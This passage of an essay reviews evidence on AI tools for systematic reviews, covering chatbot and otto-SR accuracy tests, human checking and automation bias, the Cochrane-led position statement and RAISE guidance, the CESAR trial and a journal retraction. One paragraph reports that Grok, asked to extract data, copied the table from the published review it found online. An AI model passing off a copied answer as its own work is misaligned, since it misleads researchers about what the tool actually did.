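Sollini and colleagues reached the opposite verdict, calling human researchers superior in their paper's title. They tested chatbots on their own review of actinium-225, a radioactive treatment for metastatic prostate cancer. That review had narrowed 4,362 references to 18 studies. In February and April 2025, they asked the chatbots to find the eligible papers, extract the data and write the review.

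The best chatbot, Gemini 2.5 Pro with Deep Research, found 13 of the 18 papers (72%) and listed no wrong ones. ChatGPT with o4-mini-high found nine, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet reported that it had no access to PubMed. The chatbots had to find the papers themselves, while otto-SR judged each citation in a list it was given. Gemini's 72% recall and otto-SR's 96.7% therefore measure different abilities.

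The extraction tasks were more alike, because both tests gave the models the papers and both used o3-mini-high. In February, o3-mini-high filled in 43.4% of Sollini and colleagues' table correctly, yet Cao and colleagues report 93.1% accuracy for otto-SR, a workflow that extracts data with the same model. The values and the scoring differed, but probably not enough to explain a gap of 50 percentage points. otto-SR first converted each PDF into clean text and used a purpose-built extraction process. Sollini and colleagues used one plain prompt in the chat window, to copy what a team without special skills would do. They acknowledge that this probably underestimates what the models can achieve.

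Other chatbots did well even under these conditions. DeepSeek R1 filled in 93.4% of the entries correctly and Gemini 2.5 Pro 90.9%, about the same as otto-SR. But Claude 3.7 Sonnet's score fell from 92.4% in February to 81.8% in April, although the model's name hadn't changed.

Sollini and colleagues also never measured human accuracy. Their published review was the reference standard, so they would have scored 100% by definition. If the review contained an error and a chatbot gave the right value, the chatbot would be marked wrong. Results from the other tasks support their title better. A custom version of ChatGPT agreed poorly with the human ratings of bias (kappa 0.29), and none of the chatbots wrote a satisfactory review.

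The test also showed that an AI can copy a published answer without anyone intending it. When Sollini and colleagues asked Grok to extract the data, it found their published review on the web and presented the table from it, so they had to discard the result. The Cochrane reviews may likewise have been in the models' training data, which could raise otto-SR's agreement with them. But that can't explain why otto-SR found studies that the reviews didn't contain.

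A tailored workflow doesn't guarantee good extraction either. *What Level of Automation is "Good Enough"?* (2025) tested Gemini 2.0 Flash, Grok 3 and GPT-4o-mini on trials in hypertension, diabetes and orthopaedics, using four kinds of prompt, including customised ones. The models' extractions were mostly right but consistently left out important information. Accuracy measured only on the values a model returned would not reflect those omissions.

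### Has anyone repeated the test?

No independent team appears to have repeated the otto-SR study, and outsiders have had little opportunity to try. UBC Wiki's *Otto-SR*, a guide by a health librarian, describes the tool as still unreleased in 2026. The librarian spoke with the developers in 2025 but could not assess otto-SR without access to it. The developers offered to share a beta version when they had one.

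Until someone else tests the system, all the evidence comes from the people who built it. This is common in the field. *Large language models for systematic reviews were reported to perform well* (2026) surveyed published evaluations and found that they rarely included safeguards a reader could verify. According to *PRISMA-LLM* (2026), more than half of the papers that gave AI workflows a wholly positive overall evaluation also reported at least one concern that the workflow wasn't good enough for its intended use.

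Cochrane's experience with other tools has been much less encouraging than the otto-SR results. In the Nature comment *Why AI can't be trusted to write scientific reviews*, Cochrane's editor-in-chief writes that current tools need long training periods for both the software and its operator, and that the whole process has so far taken longer per review than working by hand. The comment doesn't mention otto-SR, but it counts the time people spend on setup, which a claim of 12 reviews in two days may leave out.

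A better comparison is under way. *Cochrane Evaluation of (Semi-) Automated Review Methods (CESAR)* is the protocol for a study comparing several AI tools with a human-only process on screening and data extraction. The researchers will measure accuracy, the time people spend and whether a tool gives stable answers. They will also measure the impact of errors, so a missed trial that would change a review's result can count for more than one that wouldn't.

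## Human checking and the rules of review organisations

Two people verified otto-SR's screening and extraction for its meta-analyses, and most teams that use AI in systematic reviews also rely on a person to catch the AI's mistakes. The checker has to notice a few errors in a table that is mostly right. Few researchers have measured how often people catch such errors.

### Checking extracted data

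*Artificial intelligence-assisted data extraction with a large language model* (Gartlehner, Kugley and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment inside six systematic reviews already under way, a design the team calls a study within reviews. The experiment compared data extraction by Claude, verified by a person, with a process carried out entirely by people. The reviews yielded 9,341 data items from 63 studies. The team used Claude 2.1, Claude 3 Opus and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which have all had several successors.

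| | Claude, then a human check | People only |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 91.0% | 89.0% |
| Recall (share of the available items extracted) | 89.4% | 86.5% |
| Precision (share of extracted items that were right) | 99.2% | 98.9% |
| Major errors, share of all items | 2.5% | 2.7% |

The AI-assisted process was slightly better on every measure and saved a median of 41 minutes per study, though this figure is approximate because the researchers had trouble tracking time consistently. An earlier version of the article, *AI-Assisted Data Extraction with a Large Language Model*, concluded that a language model can improve accuracy. The published version claims only that the method may be a viable and more efficient alternative, which better describes a gain of two percentage points.

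Both processes left about four major errors per study, since each study had about 148 items and the major error rates were 2.5% and 2.7%. That isn't unusual for human work. *Faster yet Reliable Systematic Reviews with AI* (Tahmasebi, Eisele-Metzger and Gartlehner, 2026) cites research suggesting that about 15% of the data items in systematic reviews contain errors, most of them minor.

Missing items were the most common mistake in both processes, and a checker can easily overlook them. The checker can catch a wrong number by comparing a filled cell with the paper, but finding a missing item means searching the paper for something the table doesn't mention. Better prompts can reduce the problem. *What Level of Automation is "Good Enough"?* found that customised prompts raised recall by up to 15%.

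The scores are for finished tables, so they can't show how many of Claude's mistakes the checkers caught. An error-prone model with a thorough checker could produce the same scores as an accurate model whose checker approved everything. As in the otto-SR test, the scoring may also have missed errors that appeared in both extractions. According to Cochrane training slides, adjudicators went back to the published articles when the two extractions differed, and the two processes agreed on 77.2% of the items.

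Other kinds of data may be harder to extract. In *Evaluating AI Performance in Systematic Literature Reviews for HEOR*, a case study in health economics, AI-assisted extraction was 72.9% accurate on average, and about a quarter of the cost figures were wrong. *Evaluating a Large Language Model for Semi-Automated Versus Human-Only Data Extraction* (2026), a protocol posted in June, describes a further planned comparison of the two processes.

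### Do checkers defer to the AI?

People tend to accept a computer's recommendation even when they have information that contradicts it, which psychologists call automation bias. The experiment closest to systematic reviewing is *Authority Bias in Human-AI Decision Making* (2026). It tested 977 people in three groups (Western graduate students, Asian holders of bachelor's degrees and Western professionals) on screening abstracts. AI appraisals consistently biased participants' decisions. Journal prestige had little effect, except that people included irrelevant abstracts more often when they came from prestigious journals.

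The way a team organises checking can make checkers defer to the AI even more. *Bias in the loop* reports a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people reviewed AI suggestions in an annotation task. Those who had to correct the errors they flagged became less engaged and accepted more wrong suggestions. In review teams, too, whoever rejects the AI's number usually has to find the right one. It may be better to let the checker flag a doubtful value and have someone else look it up. In the same experiment, people sceptical of AI detected errors more reliably than people who liked automation, so it also matters who does the checking.

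A study of radiologists described in *Augmentation or erosion?* suggests that expertise reduces the problem but doesn't remove it. Twenty-seven radiologists read 50 mammograms with suggestions that they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust, and 12 of the other 40 were wrong. Inexperienced readers rated 79.7% of the mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 19.8% when it was wrong. For very experienced readers, the figures were 82.3% and 45.5%. These gaps somewhat overstate the harm from wrong suggestions, because correct suggestions also raise scores above what the readers would have achieved alone.

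This evidence is thin. Only one of the three experiments involved screening for a review, and none tested whether experienced reviewers spot errors in a real extraction table. Research on AI reviewing tools has mostly measured how the software performs. In *Artificial Intelligence Tools for Automating Evidence Synthesis*, Harasgama, Pearce and colleagues found 222 articles evaluating such tools up to early 2025. Nine reported effects on time or workload, and one used a randomised design.

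One precaution is to have people decide first and use the AI as a second opinion. *Understanding LLMs in Title-Abstract Screening* (2026) recommends this after its models flagged studies that the human screeners had wrongly rejected. The AI can't influence the first decision, although people may still give in too easily when told that it disagrees. But people still have to screen every record, so the review becomes more accurate but no faster.

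A team can also estimate what share of errors its checkers catch by planting some. Suppose someone alters or deletes 20 values in an AI's table, and the checker catches 16 of them along with 40 real errors. If the checker catches real errors at the same 80% rate, the table contained about 50 real errors, and about ten remain. With only 20 planted errors, however, the true rate could be as low as 56%, which would leave about 31. Some of the planted errors should be deletions, since missing items are the most common mistake.

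### The joint position statement and RAISE

In November 2025 four organisations that publish systematic reviews adopted a common position on AI. Cochrane and JBI work mainly on health care, the Campbell Collaboration on social policy, and the Collaboration for Environmental Evidence on the environment. *Position statement on artificial intelligence (AI) use in evidence synthesis* (Flemyng, Noel-Storr and colleagues, 2025) allows review authors to use AI, with human oversight, if they can show that it won't compromise the review's rigour or integrity. Review authors remain responsible for the whole review, including any mistakes the AI makes.

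Authors have to disclose any AI that makes or suggests a judgment. This covers decisions on eligibility, extraction, risk of bias and certainty of evidence, as well as drafts of text about how strong the evidence is. They generally don't have to disclose help with spelling and grammar. A disclosure should include:

- the tool's name and version, and the dates of use
- the tasks it did and any changes the authors made to it
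- evidence that it is sound enough for this particular review, including how the authors tested it
- the authors' financial and other interests in the tool, and who funds it
- its limitations and their likely effect on the review

Where practical, authors should also publish their prompts, the outputs and the code. The Grok climate paper would not have met this standard, because its human authors refused to release their prompts. Authors should settle most of these matters in the protocol, before the review begins.

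Authors find it easier to name a tool than to justify using it. *Efficacy and safety of maternal RSV vaccination*, a systematic review that used Claude Opus 4.8, has a clear paragraph on AI use. It lists the model's tasks, such as prioritising records and verifying extraction, and states that the human author made all final judgments. The paragraph gives no evidence that the model does these tasks well, though the four organisations would want such evidence from their own authors.

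The position statement supports a longer set of recommendations called Responsible use of AI in Evidence Synthesis (RAISE). The support isn't independent, because nine of the statement's 13 authors also wrote RAISE. The fourth version of RAISE, from March 2026, sorts uses of AI into five categories, which Cochrane reproduces. In the first, reviewers may use the output directly. In the second, they must read and correct all of it. In the third, they must measure the tool's performance within the review before relying on it. The fourth is for exploratory use only, and the fifth is not acceptable. Search agents such as Elicit and Undermind are acceptable for getting a first sense of a literature, but not for the formal search.

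Cochrane's *What factors should you consider when deciding whether to use AI tools* currently advises authors to "proceed with mitigations" when using tools based on large language models. The mitigation is either to have a person verify the output or to validate the tool within the review, for example by checking a sample of the studies it excluded. Validation is often the stronger safeguard because it produces an error rate, which verification does only if the team also tests the person checking. The experiments on deference suggest that teams should do this.

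Under RAISE, toolmakers should also explain publicly how their tools work, declare their funding and publish full evaluations, including disappointing ones. They should not market a tool for use in reviews without robust evidence that it works, or require users to hand over their data for future development.

Farhad Shokraneh, a specialist in systematic reviews, told The New Republic (*How AI Is Reshaping Science’s Most Trusted Tool*) that the guidance is very general and tells people what to do but not how. The categories in the fourth version partly answer this criticism because they refer to specific tasks and tools. But RAISE doesn't settle how accurate a tool has to be. Gartlehner says in *What makes Cochrane’s new AI study innovative?* that reviewers have no agreed standard for "good enough" performance.

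### Cochrane's trial of two tools

Cochrane asked developers for tools to test and received 48 submissions in late 2025. Cochrane staff kept 18 that covered screening or data extraction, were already available and would be affordable. They scored these, giving double weight to alignment with RAISE and to the quality of each tool's evaluations. Seven expert advisers then considered the nine highest-scoring tools, dropped two that lacked public evaluations and ranked the rest.

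The advisers' top choices were Laser AI and Nested Knowledge, and the other five went on a reserve list. Gartlehner's slides, *Cochrane Evaluation of (Semi-) Automated Review Methods*, give the nine tools' scores for alignment with RAISE. Nested Knowledge scored highest, with 8 out of 10, but Laser AI scored 6, lower than Otto-SR, Elicit and two others, which scored 7. Alignment with RAISE therefore didn't decide the ranking by itself. Nobody at Cochrane had tried the tools at this stage. The staff and advisers relied on what the developers told them, and Cochrane stresses that selection is not an endorsement.

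The trial, the CESAR study mentioned earlier, takes place within about 15 Cochrane review updates. For each task, the researchers compare people alone, people using a tool and the tool alone. They also run the fully automated tasks ten times in one day to see whether the results change. They will drop a tool from data extraction if its recall is below 90%, or if the upper end of its confidence interval is below 98%. For screening, the thresholds are 80% and 95%.

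These limits come largely from a survey of what people expect of evidence synthesis that involves AI, and current human practice might not meet them. In the earlier study within reviews, recall was 89.4% for Claude with a human checker (95% interval 88.6% to 90.1%) and 86.5% for people alone (85.7% to 87.3%). If CESAR measures recall in the same way, both would fail. A high standard is reasonable for a tool that thousands of reviewers might adopt, but a tool could fail the trial and still extract data more completely than the people it would assist.

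CESAR had no published results by mid-September 2026, but Cochrane (2026) expected findings later that year. The only early sign is the remark by Cochrane's editor-in-chief that the tools have so far made reviews slower.

Gartlehner, who leads the trial, also works for RTI International, a research institute that bought a stake in Nested Knowledge in 2024. Gartlehner discloses this in the slides and reports no personal connection with either tool. The conflict is a good reason to publish the raw decisions, so that someone without a stake can recalculate the scores.

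### Who tests the tools?

Cochrane's requirement for public evaluations helps only if readers can trust them. *Large language models for systematic reviews were reported to perform well* examined 229 studies that tested language models on 440 reviewing tasks. Only one of the 440 tasks had a test set that researchers reported locking before they refined their prompts. Without that safeguard, a team can fit its prompt to the test records, which inflates the score. Some teams may have locked the test set without reporting it, but readers cannot tell.

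Reporting was also poor on other points. On a scale from 0 to 1, the studies averaged 0.12 for information about a protocol and 0.30 for details of the model. The studies claimed that the AI outperformed a comparator on 64.8% of the tasks and was ready for practical use on 47.5%, though they almost always qualified the second claim. Christian Cao, who led the work on otto-SR, is a co-author of this critique.

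Developers usually know a tool best, but they also have the most to gain from a favourable account. Retraction Watch's *‘Disappointed’: Cochrane journal asked researchers to publish article, then retracted it* describes how a Cochrane journal faced this problem. In January 2025, *Cochrane Evidence Synthesis and Methods* invited Kevin Kallmes, the founder of Nested Knowledge, to submit an article about AutoLit, the company's reviewing software. Kallmes and five colleagues wrote one on how to use it, giving their affiliations and noting that they held equity in the company.

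The journal published the article that October and retracted it on 1 June 2026. Cochrane had noticed that the article lacked a separate conflict-of-interest statement, asked for one, and then realised that the authors' ties to the company breached its policy. The retraction notice attributes the publication to an "editorial oversight". Kallmes had asked for a correction instead. Nathan Schachtman, a lawyer interested in conflicts of interest, called the affair a "huge embarrassment" for Cochrane because its editors had solicited the article knowing who the authors were.

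The authors agreed to the retraction. Kallmes (2026) stresses in *Statement from authors* that they had fully disclosed their interests and that nobody found misconduct. They plan to publish the article elsewhere and hope the case will lead to a clear route for developers to describe their methods.

The retraction isn't evidence that AutoLit works badly. I think Cochrane can reasonably bar people from evaluating products they own, because disclosing a bias doesn't remove it. That reasoning is weaker for an article that explains how to use a product, and the product's makers may be the best people to write one. A journal could publish such articles under a clear label and leave claims about accuracy to independent researchers.

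### Should software do the whole review?

The editor-in-chief of Cochrane argues in the Nature comment that machines can't replace specialists in framing a useful question, judging which studies are relevant or working out what the results mean for patients. The editor also objects that private companies make most of the tools and keep their workings secret, so outsiders can't check whether a tool favours trials with good results for one drug company.

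Secrecy makes such a bias harder to find, but a reviewer can still test for it from outside. The reversed-result test described earlier requires only the tool's decisions on altered abstracts, and a reviewer can use the same method by changing the manufacturer's name instead of the result. However, the company would have to permit repeated runs, and a later update could make the test's findings obsolete.

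The comment proposes using AI to build shared collections of structured data, which people would verify. One team reviewing malaria treatments for children and another reviewing them for adults could then share the same data instead of each screening the same studies and extracting data from them. Thorough checking would be more feasible because people would check each study only once, but any error they missed would spread to every review that used the collection.

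People who favour more automation point to how long reviews take. A medical review typically takes 10 to 14 months, according to The New Republic, and early in the COVID-19 pandemic even accelerated reviews were often out of date when they appeared. Ella Flemyng, Cochrane's head of editorial policy and lead author of the joint position statement, told the magazine that the current way of working is "not sustainable". Some review authors also unknowingly cite retracted papers, and most of the affected reviews remain uncorrected a year after the authors have been notified, according to the University of Cambridge's *Will AI speed literature reviews or derail them entirely*.

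Delay and AI error can both cause a review to miss eligible trials, so you can compare their effects. Suppose 60 eligible trials exist when a team runs its search, the review comes out a year later, and researchers publish ten more trials every year. Even if the review included all 60, it would contain 60 of 70 trials (86%) on the day it appeared and 60 of 90 (67%) two years later. An AI system that repeated the whole process every month and found 80% of the eligible trials each time would be more complete than the review from about six months after publication.

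Readers can see from a human review's search date that it can't contain anything newer, and they can look for recent trials themselves. They get no such warning about the trials an AI dropped, which may also have different results from the ones it kept. A sensible compromise is to have software look for new trials continuously, while people confirm any that would change the conclusion and regularly check samples of what the software rejected.

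For many questions, people won't wait for a systematic review. Soares-Weiser, in *Why evidence synthesis matters in the age of AI*, cites a British poll of 2,000 people in which one in seven used chatbots for health advice instead of seeing a doctor. An imperfect synthesis may be better than what they would otherwise read. After the US health secretary disputed the claim that vaccines don't cause autism, the New Republic's writer asked Elicit whether they do. Elicit reported that studies consistently found no association, and rephrasing the question didn't change the answer. But this question is famous and well settled, so the test is weak evidence of how Elicit would handle a live dispute.

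CESAR should provide some evidence on full automation, because in one of its arms the tools screen and extract without help. However, Cochrane excluded products that carry out several tasks in a row without human oversight, so the trial can show whether software can safely do a single task alone, but not whether it can produce an entire review.
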